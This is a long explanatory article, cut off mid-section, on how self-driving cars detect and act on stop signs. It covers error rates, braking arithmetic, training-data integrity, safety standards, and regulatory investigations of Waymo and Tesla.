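# Misread stop signs in self-driving cars and the assurance of training data

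## How an automated car reads a stop sign

A stop sign requires a driver to stop completely and check that the junction is clear before driving on. In most countries it is a red octagon with a white word on it, such as STOP in most of Europe and the English-speaking world, ALTO in Mexico or PARE in Brazil. Japan uses an inverted red triangle. Road authorities chose the shape, colour and reflective coating for human eyes, but a self-driving car has to recognise the sign from camera images. Its software learns to do this from a large collection of images labelled by people, rather than from a description written by an engineer. If the labels are wrong, or the images leave out the kind of sign that the car later meets, the software may misread a real sign and the car may enter a junction without slowing.

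Traffic sign recognition is the function that finds signs in images and identifies each one. It belongs to perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its signs. In *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Carlton and Eshete (2023) apply the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to this function. They use "traffic sign recognition" for both systems that only show a sign on the dashboard and systems that make the car respond to it.

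### From the image to the brakes

The classical design is a chain of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists sensing, localization on a map, perception, prediction of what other road users will do, planning and control. For a stop sign, it helps to divide perception further, which gives the following stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
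|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Light from the road | A grid of pixels, many times a second |
| Detection | One image | Boxes around regions that probably hold a sign |
| Classification | The pixels inside a box | A class, such as "stop", with a score |
| Tracking | Boxes from successive images | One continuous record for each physical sign |
| Map matching | Tracked signs, the car's position, a stored map | The signs that apply to the car's own lane |
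| Planning | Applicable signs, other road users and their likely movements | A path with a speed at each point, zero at the stop line |
| Control | The planned path and speeds | Commands to brakes, throttle and steering |

As a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, its software receives each camera image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At first the sign covers very few of those pixels. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, reports that a sign 200 metres away can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. Apparent width doubles when distance halves, so the same sign is about 40 pixels wide at 50 metres. The study's system also uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A sign's reflective coating returns those pulses strongly, which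 helps the system locate distant signs, but it still relies mainly on the camera.

*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) splits recognition into two steps, as most descriptions do. Detection draws boxes around regions likely to contain a sign, and classification then determines which sign, if any, is in each box. A typical classifier gives each of its classes a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1. It might give 0.96 to "stop" and 0.03 to "no entry", and the software picks the class with the highest score. Some networks do both steps at once, and the order can also vary. Lazar and colleagues first link the boxes over time, then prioritize readable signs for fine classification.

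Tracking links the boxes that show the same physical sign from one image to the next. At 50 km/h a car covers the last 100 metres in about seven seconds. At 36 images a second, the rate that Nebot and Berrio Perez give for Tesla's system, it takes about 260 images in that time. A tracker can keep following a sign through an image in which the detector found nothing, but it can also lose a sign that the detector found. Common trackers assume steady motion, whereas a sign grows and moves outward in the image faster and faster as the car approaches. On a set of deliberately difficult scenes, Lazar and colleagues' detector alone recovered 73% of the labelled signs. Adding either of two standard trackers lowered that to 68% or 69%, while adding their own tracker, which allows for acceleration, raised it to 74%.

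A sign that the car has read correctly may still apply to other traffic, for instance on a parallel side road. Map matching is used to filter out such signs. Lazar and colleagues compare the sign's position with the lanes on a stored map and discard signs that are more than 100 metres away or visible only from behind. Their better rule for matching signs to lanes kept 89% of the signs that applied to the car, but only 64% of the signs it kept were relevant. These figures cover all kinds of sign, with no separate results for stop signs. A map can also serve as a plausibility check. *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a stop sign on a highway just after a speed limit of 120, a combination so unlikely that the car should not brake.

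The planner receives the signs kept by the earlier stages and sets a speed for each point of the path. Braking to a stop from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a gentle 3 m/s² takes 32 metres. If the sign enters the planner's list only 20 metres before the line, the car needs 4.8 m/s², which passengers will feel as hard braking. The controller then turns the planned speeds into brake commands. In a strictly modular design, neither the planner nor the controller rechecks the image. If the stop sign is missing from both the list and the map, the planner computes a path as if the junction had no stop sign.

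### Misses and false stops

A miss occurs when a stop sign is present but the system does not report it as a stop sign. It can be either a non-detection or a misclassification. In a non-detection, the system draws no box around the sign, so the later stages have no record of it. In a misclassification, the system draws a box but assigns it the wrong class, such as a speed limit. The distinction helps trace the fault back to the training data, because a non-detection may point to images in which nobody drew a box around the sign, while a misclassification may point to boxes that were labeled incorrectly.

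A false stop, the opposite of a miss, is a report of a stop sign where none applies to the car. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard can cause one at the detection stage, and a neighbouring road's sign can cause one if map matching fails to remove it. Map matching can also wrongly discard a correctly read sign that does apply to the car. The car then has no instruction to stop, as with a miss, but the error should not be counted as one because the camera side of the system read the sign correctly.

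Published error rates depend on these definitions. Lazar and colleagues report an "object miss ratio" of 0.49% over 221,068 driving sequences from more than 60 countries. This ratio is the number of undetected signs divided by the number of signs that human annotators had confirmed. A stop sign that the system detected but misread as a speed limit sign does not count as a miss. The figure does not contradict the 74% above, which comes from different and harder scenes.

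A miss rate per image is easy to compute, but how often the car fails to stop depends on the approach-level miss rate, which is the share of approaches in which the car never registers the sign in time. The two rates can differ greatly. If a model misses the sign in one image in ten at random, it will almost never miss it in all 260 images of an approach. If the misses are instead concentrated in approaches where the sign is behind foliage or has a design new to the model, it may miss the sign in every image of those approaches, and the car may drive through.

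### Learning from labelled images

Early sign recognition systems used rules that engineers wrote by hand, based on colour, shape and edges. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these systems needed manual tuning and worked poorly when the surroundings changed. Today's systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the values of these weights.

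Training requires labels, which are the answers attached to images. For detection, the label is a box around each sign, and for classification it is the name of the sign's class. The network produces scores for an image, and a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the label. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is the network's score for the labelled class. If the label is "stop", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and one of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The procedure does not check the labels, so if a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", training pushes the network towards classifying it as a speed limit sign.

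A network can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so developers measure its performance on a test set kept out of training. TS-1M, a collection by Zhao and colleagues, has 1,033,947 training images and 233,611 test images in 454 classes. The image count includes altered copies made to enlarge the set. Zhao and colleagues gathered the images from many existing datasets and internet sources with conflicting class definitions, so they had to reconcile the labels, partly by manual review, and decide which classes a network could choose from.

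A test result is more informative when the test images closely resemble the roads where the car will drive. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on images from 14 European countries and scored it by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it finds the signs and how accurately it places boxes around them. The detector scored 0.55 on test images from the same collection but only 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide collection, which was recorded with the same sensor configuration. Further training on the worldwide images raised the worldwide score to 0.65.

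### Driver assistance and automated driving

The consequences of a missed stop sign depend on whether a human or the system is driving. The engineering body SAE International publishes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the complete driving task. At these levels no human has to watch the road while the system is driving, although at Level 3 one must be ready to take over on request. SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and excludes features that only inform or warn from its definition of driving automation. The everyday term "driver assistance" covers both, since the system steers, brakes or warns while a human remains responsible.

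Carlton and Eshete's examples from 2023 range from driver aids to driverless taxis. Volvo's system displayed speed limits on the instrument panel and could sound a warning. Ford's adjusted the cruising speed to the signs it read. Tesla was testing a feature that slowed the car to a halt at stop signs and traffic lights while the driver supervised. Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel. A driver whose dashboard display leaves out a stop sign loses a reminder but can still see the sign, whereas nobody in a driverless taxi is responsible for noticing a sign the car misses.

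Supervised systems have features of both categories. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as performing the entire driving task to a chosen destination while the driver monitors it. By the definitions above, this is still driver assistance, but the car acts on the signs it recognises, so a missed sign can cause harm unless the driver notices in time that the car is not braking.

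### Networks that go straight from images to a path

Since about 2024 several manufacturers have been moving away from the chain of modules. In an end-to-end design, one network takes in camera images, often with other sensor data and the intended route, and outputs either a path or steering and acceleration commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this change with version 12 of its software in 2024.

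An end-to-end network may never output "stop sign". People use the term "end-to-end" loosely, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers systems that keep a good deal of internal structure but are end-to-end in that their training centres on the final driving behaviour. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two varieties. Some methods map an image, the car's own measurements and a command directly to an action, with no separate perception step. Others learn object detection as a side task, which gives engineers something to inspect. Without that side task, nobody can count missed detections, and a tester can only observe whether the car stopped.

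The labels also change. These networks usually begin by imitating recorded human driving, so the label for an image of a stop sign is whatever the driver did there, even if that was a rolling stop. Developers then refine the network with rewards for safe behaviour, often in simulation. Some also keep a conventional system as a backup. In NVIDIA's design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, a rule-based stack runs alongside the network and takes over when a monitor finds confidence too low.

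### Two senses of data integrity

Whichever design a manufacturer chooses, the car's behaviour depends on its training data. Integrity, the usual word for the soundness of data, has two meanings. The narrow one comes from computer security. NIST's glossary entry *data integrity* defines it as the property that nobody has altered the data without authorization in storage, during processing or in transit. Another definition in the entry also covers accidental change and loss. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* uses the wide sense, which requires data to be correct and accurate from collection through every later use. In this sense, honest mistakes are integrity failures, and so are stickers that make a car misread a road sign, because they corrupt the input even when the training data are sound.

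If an intruder gets into a manufacturer's storage and changes the label on a picture of a stop sign from "stop" to "speed limit", the data loses its integrity in the narrow sense. The change is data poisoning if the intruder means to alter what the trained model does. If a tired annotator instead chose "speed limit" when the picture first came in, and nobody has changed the file since, the data has integrity in the narrow sense but not in the wide sense, because the label is unaltered but wrong. The network learns the same wrong answer in both cases. A digital fingerprint of the file, taken when the label was first saved, would reveal the intruder's change, but the annotator's file would pass the check because its label was already wrong when the fingerprint was taken.

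## Why a missed stop sign is a distinctive hazard

The harm a wrong label in a training set can cause depends on the junction where a car meets a real sign. At a two-way stop, only drivers on the minor road face a stop sign. Drivers on the main road have priority and do not slow down. There are no traffic lights, so the stop sign may be the only thing that determines who goes first. If an automated car misses it, two vehicles can reach the same spot at the same moment without either braking. The collision is often side-on, with little more than a door between a car's occupants and the other vehicle.

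*Analysis of Motor-Vehicle Crashes at Stop Signs in Four U.S. Cities* (Retting, Weinstein and Solomon, 2003) estimated that about 700,000 police-reported crashes happened at US stop signs each year, roughly a third of them with injuries. That estimate is now more than twenty years old. In the police reports from the four cities, about 70% of the crashes involved a stop sign violation. In around two-thirds of those violations, the driver claimed to have stopped first, and many of these drivers said they had been unable to see the approaching traffic. If those claims were true, most of the human drivers who violated a stop sign had not missed it. They crashed after pulling out slowly from the line, whereas a car that has missed the sign may enter the junction at full speed.

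### An error without an alarm

When a camera fails outright, the car's diagnostics can detect the lost signal and stop the car. They can't detect a missed stop sign, because the planner receives the same list of signs it would receive on a road without one. Most misses would also end harmlessly because nobody happened to be crossing, and these leave little for engineers to find in the driving logs, whereas a false stop leaves a record of unexplained braking.

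A robotaxi that crashed on 8 May 2026 also had no stop instruction in view, although the instruction had come from a police officer rather than a sign. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a minor site's account of a recall filing by the robotaxi company Waymo, officers were directing traffic by hand and the car stopped when one of them waved it to a halt. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the outline. Unlike a car that misses a stop sign, this one had responded to the instruction, but its software treated the junction as open once it could no longer see the officer.

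A false stop usually does less harm than a missed stop sign. When a car stops where it need not, the likely harm is a rear-end crash. Rear-end crashes made up about 12% of the crashes at real stop signs in the four-city study, and they become more dangerous as speed rises. On an ordinary urban street, though, the following driver is already watching the car ahead, can see its brake lights and is supposed to leave room.

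This difference in harm affects how probable a stop sign should be before the system reports one. Let *p* be the probability that the sign is a stop sign, *M* the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false stop. Reporting a stop sign is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false stop, the system should report a stop sign whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. A classifier that picks the highest score would label a sign scored at 0.30 for "stop" and 0.60 for "speed limit" as a speed limit sign.

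A threshold of 2% would be impractical. A network's scores are often poor estimates of probability, and other signs so outnumber stop signs that even a small rate of false alarms would make the car stop constantly. The relative harm of a false alarm and a missed sign also varies with the road. A needless stop on a motorway may be as dangerous as a missed stop sign in a quiet suburb.

### Speed limits, traffic lights and pedestrians

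Misreading a speed limit is an error of degree. A car that reads 50 as 60 travels with 44% more kinetic energy than it should, which makes a crash more severe, but it still keeps its distance and brakes for whatever it detects. Large errors, such as reading 30 as 80, are much worse, and so are small ones near children. In October 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It gives no cause, so it is not yet clear whether the cars misread the signs or read them correctly and drove too fast anyway.

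Missing a red light is about as dangerous as missing a stop sign, because cross traffic has a green light and does not expect anyone to cross. Automated cars do run red lights, as a Waymo car did in Dallas. A map helps with the two errors in different ways. It can record that a junction has traffic lights, so the software can detect a problem if the camera finds none, but it cannot supply their current colour. A stop sign never changes, so a correct map entry is enough to tell the car to stop. If the map has no entry, however, nothing prompts the software to look for a sign the camera has missed.

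Missing a pedestrian can be the worst error, but a self-driving car has more safeguards against it than against missing a stop sign. A person is a solid object in or near the car's path, so lidar and radar can detect something there even if the camera software cannot identify it, and the planner can brake for an unidentified obstacle. A stop sign stands beside the road, outside the car's path. Lidar may detect a metal plate on a post, but braking for every such plate would be useless, so the car has to identify the plate as a stop sign.

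### What stands between a miss and a crash

Only some missed stop signs lead to the situation at the start of this section. A car that misses the sign at an all-way stop enters out of turn, but every other driver also faces a sign, so the vehicles it might hit are stationary or just pulling away, and their drivers have time to hold back. Many other stop signs are on residential streets where traffic is slow. In both places, pedestrians who step out expecting the car to stop are still at risk.

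A map also removes much of the danger where it is complete, but it will lack a sign put up last week, a temporary sign at roadworks or one held by a flagger. The last defence is the car's detection of cross traffic. A car that has missed the sign can still brake for a vehicle on a collision course if it detects the vehicle early enough to stop. Buildings, hedges and parked vans often prevent such early detection. Because a restricted view is one of the reasons road authorities install stop signs, this defence is weakest at some of the junctions where the sign is most needed.

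Invented numbers can show how these defences combine. Suppose a car misses the sign on one approach in 1,000, the map lacks the sign in one in 20 of those cases, a vehicle is on a collision course in one in ten, and evasion fails in one in ten. Together, these rates give one crash in two million approaches. In its October 2025 paper opening an investigation of Waymo, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At one stop sign per mile, the invented rates would produce about one crash a week.

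Multiplying the rates also assumes that the failures are independent, which they often are not. A newly installed sign of an unfamiliar design may be missing from both the training images and the map. If the map lacked the sign in half of the misses rather than one in 20, the same calculation would give ten crashes a week. The hazard is therefore concentrated at two-way stops with fast cross traffic, poor sight lines and an out-of-date map.

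### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car makers can turn such judgements into a rating using ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles. The rating combines three factors. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, rates how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, rather than how often the failure happens. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates how likely the driver or other people involved are to avoid the harm. At C3, fewer than nine in ten would avoid it.

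The standard's table converts the three ratings into a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level as the table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
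|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed two-way stop at 50 km/h, traffic crossing, no human driver | S3 | E3 | C3 | C |
| The same, with an attentive driver supervising | S3 | E3 | C2 | B |
| Missed all-way stop at 30 km/h, no human driver | S2 | E3 | C2 | A |
| False stop at 50 km/h with a car following | S1 | E4 | C2 | A |

The exposure rating depends on how the team defines the situation. If the team counts every approach to a two-way stop, rather than only those with traffic crossing, exposure in a city rises to E4 and the driverless case moves to level D. The supervised case optimistically assumes that the driver will intervene in time, with only a second or two to react. A driver who has watched the car stop correctly many times may well react too late, which would move controllability to C3.

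ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. If a network works as its developers built it but still misses a stop sign, that case falls under ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. Both standards consider severity and controllability.

### Headline accuracy and the stop sign

A single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate on stop signs. For example, a model that makes 50 errors on a test set of 10,000 signs is 99.5% accurate. If the set includes 300 stop signs and the model misses 30 of them, its error rate on stop signs is 10%. The other 20 errors are spread over 9,700 signs, a rate of about 0.2%, so the model is nearly 50 times as likely to fail on a stop sign as on another sign.

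Overall accuracy can rise even as a model misses more stop signs. A revised model with 40 errors, 36 of them on stop signs, scores 99.6% but misses 12% of stop signs. A model that misread every stop sign but no other sign would still score 97%. Averaging the accuracy of each class, a common remedy for unequal class sizes, does not help much when there are many classes. In a collection with 454 classes, such as Zhao and colleagues' TS-1M, a 10% miss rate on stop signs lowers the average by about 0.02 percentage points.

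A separate miss rate for stop signs is the obvious correction, but it comes from a much smaller sample. With 30 misses in 300 images, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 7% to 14% for the miss rate, and that assumes the images show 300 independent signs rather than several photographs of the same ones. The rate also counts all misses equally, although a car that read a stop sign as "give way" would still slow and look for traffic, while one that read it as a speed limit would not. If the test uses single images, the rate also doesn't measure how often a car would miss a sign over its whole approach.

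### Waymo and the school buses

The best-documented failures to stop on real roads involve school buses. American school buses have flashing red lights and a small stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out while children get on and off. All 50 states require drivers to stop for these signals, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. Because these signs move with the buses, a self-driving car can't use a map to locate them.

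NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed the extended stop arm and drove close to students who were getting off. Given the fleet's mileage, the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already occurred. The Austin school district soon documented 19 such incidents. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped operating at the times the district had requested and whether it planned a recall.

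Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Their software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. By this account, the car responded to the bus correctly and then overrode its own response, so the failure arose in prediction and planning, well after perception.

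The remedy gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company linked 12 citations to the fault but no collisions, and dated the first known event to 22 September.

That explanation may not cover every case. Atlanta's public schools reported six incidents between May and 11 November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Incidents also continued after the remedy. A spokesman for the Austin district told CBS News that Waymo received a 20th citation after saying it had fixed the problem.

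*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. The car's software then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

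This failure looks quite different from the one in the recall. The software had not resolved a question of perception, and a remote agent gave it the wrong answer. It is unclear whether the vehicle would have stayed stopped without that reply, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The case weakens the common reassurance that a remote human will catch what the software cannot resolve. It provides no evidence about an ordinary miss, in which the software registers no uncertainty and therefore sends no query to a remote agent.

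On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The figure of 3,067 often quoted in the press is the size of the original recall. NHTSA states that most of the incidents it identified came after the remedy date. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as wanting to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports".

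"A majority" is hard to interpret because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, points out. Without the total and the miles driven near school buses before and after the fix, outsiders cannot work out whether the rate fell. Waymo replied, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it has received no citations since March 2026. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because someone has to record the violation and then issue a citation. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

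Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 help to separate failures of recognition from failures of decision. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. The cars had recognised the hazard but responded too weakly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo says the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the zone is closest to missing a stop sign, although it involves a whole scene rather than a single sign.

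### Tesla's rolling stops and red lights

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles (recall number 22V-037) because of a setting in its Full Self-Driving software, then a test version that drivers had to supervise. The setting let the car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had designed this behavior, and no error of perception was involved. The car could roll through only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update and knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

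The car recognised the stop sign and, by design, did not fully obey it, so better training images would have made no difference. Tesla's conditions also describe fairly well when failing to stop is least dangerous, and they exclude two-way stops.

A larger investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations in general. It covers 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report on the opening, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. NHTSA was then reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of those six caused injuries. Some owners complained that the system did not recognise traffic lights accurately, and others that it failed to stop fully at a red light. The first complaint would point to perception and the second could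 equally be a planning fault, but a driver in the car cannot easily tell which it was.

NHTSA opened this case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of its defect process, and it appears to remain there. Reports in 2026 that NHTSA had raised its Tesla investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage, refer to a different case. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the other case is about how the system handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

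### Training data in the official record

No known published finding attributes any of these incidents to training data. The two failures with the clearest explanations, Waymo's cars pulling away from school buses and Tesla's rolling stops, happened after the car had registered that it should stop.

That does not rule out training data as a cause in the other cases, or entirely in Waymo's. In its recall report on the school bus defect, Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Elsewhere in the report, the company attributes the behaviour to a changed prediction method, but does not explain whether the change was in code that engineers wrote or in a network trained on recorded traffic. If it was in a network, the recordings may have contained too few encounters with stopped school buses, or the fault may have been unrelated to the recordings. Similarly, a car can fail to recognise a construction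 zone because its training images included few like it, or because a truck was blocking the camera.

The record is also skewed toward incidents involving school buses, which carry cameras that film passing cars. School districts have a strong reason to review that footage. An ordinary stop sign on an empty street has no camera and no one checking for violations, so a car that missed the sign and crossed safely would probably never appear in a regulator's file.

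## How a perception error becomes a driving decision

When the software fails to recognise a stop sign in one camera image, it can usually try again on another image a fraction of a second later. The system may also have a map, other sensors and a planner with its own rules. As a result, many perception errors never affect braking. Whether an error does depends mainly on how far the car is from the stop line when the system recognises the sign, and on whether later attempts fail for the same reason as the first.

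### The distance budget

The braking distance worked out earlier leaves out the road that a car covers before its brakes act. Adding it gives:

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The delay before the car brakes includes processing the images, confirming the sign and building up pressure in the brakes. At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), the car travels about 8 metres during a half-second delay. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² takes another 41 metres, so the system has to recognise the sign about 49 metres before the line. A hard stop at 7 m/s², near the limit of tyres on dry asphalt, takes about 25 metres including the delay.

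If the car recognises the sign between 49 and 25 metres away, it still stops at the line, but later recognition means harder braking. If it recognises the sign any closer than 25 metres, it overruns the line. At 20 metres, it has 12 metres left after the delay, and even under hard braking it crosses the line into the junction at about 19 mph. It has lost about 70% of its kinetic energy by then, which would make a crash much less severe.

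Tyres grip less on a wet road, and grip limits how quickly a car can brake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. A coefficient of 0.4 limits deceleration to about 4 m/s². The table applies the formula with a half-second delay.

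| Speed | Gentle stop (3 m/s²) | Hardest stop, dry (7 m/s²) | Hardest stop, wet (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 26 m | 15 m | 21 m |
| 35 mph | 49 m | 25 m | 38 m |
| 45 mph | 78 m | 39 m | 61 m |

A system that recognises the sign at 49 metres can still stop gently from 35 mph in the rain, so passengers may notice no difference. But rain removes most of the margin for late recognition. The car that recognised the sign at 20 metres now crosses the line at 27 mph instead of 19. Rain also makes signs harder to see, so late recognition becomes more likely when the car needs more distance to stop.

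Small delays and distance errors also reduce the room left for braking. In the road trials of *RACF* (2026), a framework for correcting errors in a car's distance estimates, the car brakes after several detections of the sign, and one processing cycle takes about 49 milliseconds. At 35 mph, the car travels 2.3 metres while waiting for three such cycles. A system that identifies the sign correctly but places it 10 metres too far away has 10 metres less to brake in than it calculates.

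### Many looks at one sign

Suppose the system makes *m* separate attempts to detect a sign, misses it in each with probability *p*, and stores it in memory after one success. It misses the sign entirely only if every attempt fails, which has probability *p*ᵐ if the attempts are independent. With *p* = 0.5 and five attempts, this is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so a detector that fails half the time would still register about 97% of signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) use this formula with two to five attempts in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They reason that commercial systems can register a sign within a second, and that at normal speeds a sign stays in view for at least two to five seconds.

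A look here means a stretch of the approach that spans many images. At 35 mph and 36 images a second, the car moves 43 centimetres between images, so neighbouring images are almost identical.

A look is useful only if it comes early enough for the car to brake. If the sign becomes readable at 80 metres, a car at 35 mph reaches the 49-metre point two seconds later. With one look a second and *p* = 0.5, it can no longer stop gently on 25% of approaches. By the 25-metre point it has had three looks, and on 12.5% of approaches it can no longer stop at the line. To get five looks before that point, it would need to read the sign from just over 100 metres.

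The formula breaks down when the looks fail for a common reason. If they all succeed or all fail together, extra looks add nothing, and the car loses the sign with probability *p*, which here is 50% rather than 3%. Real systems fall somewhere between. Let *s* be the share of approaches on which a common cause defeats every look, and *p* the probability of a miss per look on all other approaches. Then:

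approach-level miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*ᵐ

Two systems that each miss the sign in 5% of looks can have very different miss rates per approach. Suppose each gets five looks per approach. If the first system's misses are random, it misses the sign in all five looks on about one in three million approaches. If the second system fails throughout 1% of approaches and its remaining misses are random, the rate is about one in 100. A faster camera can shrink the second term of the formula, but it doesn't change *s*.

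Faults in training data tend to add to *s*. A trained network gives the same scores for the same pixels, and a sign's design does not change as a car approaches it. Suppose annotators labelled every hand-held stop sign, the kind that road workers carry, as "other sign". The network would learn the wrong answer for all such signs. Each new image of a road worker's sign shows the same pattern slightly larger, so the network will probably misclassify it again. Random camera noise, by contrast, changes from one image to the next. The data fault also persists from day to day and affects every car with the same software, so a second car following the first would probably misread the sign too.

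*AdROD* (2026), a study of defences against altered signs, shows that a higher image rate helps little when the same cause of error is present in every image. Its simulated car stops once it has detected the sign in three images within a short time, two of them consecutive. With an ordinary sign, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a printed pattern on the sign and no defence, missed stops rose steeply with speed. Running perception less often than the usual 20 times a second made little difference. Although the cause was the pattern and not a data fault, it too was present in every image.

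### Memory and false stops

Memory makes false stops more likely. If each of *m* looks has a probability *p* of detecting a stop sign that is not there, and the system remembers the first such detection, the car acts on a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. A false-alarm rate of 1% per look becomes 4.9% over five looks. At *p* = 0.5, the value at which memory cuts misses to 3%, the probability of a false stop is 97%.

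Designers can limit this by requiring confirmation. If the system needs two detections in five looks instead of one, the 4.9% falls to 0.1%. However, a detector that misses a real sign in half its looks will then miss 19% of real signs entirely, rather than 3%. Waiting for confirmation also uses up some of the stopping distance. These figures again assume that looks are independent, but a picture of a stop sign on a billboard looks like a stop sign in every image, so requiring two detections will not remove it.

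Even persistent false detections do not always stop the car. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried printed patterns designed to make a driving system detect a stop sign. Several trials produced a high proportion of stop-sign detections, but the car kept going, and the paper leaves explaining this to future work. The formula for false stops describes a system that stores a single detection and stops for it, and not every system works that way.

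### What tracking, maps and other sensors repair

Tracking fills short gaps in detection. A typical tracker starts a record of an object after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it after a set number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses settings of four and six, taken from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. At 20 images a second, six misses last 0.3 seconds. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses the sign in any given six in a row is below 5%. At a 90% miss rate, the chance is 53%. A tracker that deletes a record only after 40 consecutive misses would rarely drop the sign even at the 90% rate. But it still needs four consecutive detections to start a record, and a detector that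 finds the sign in one image in ten has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it in any given four in a row.

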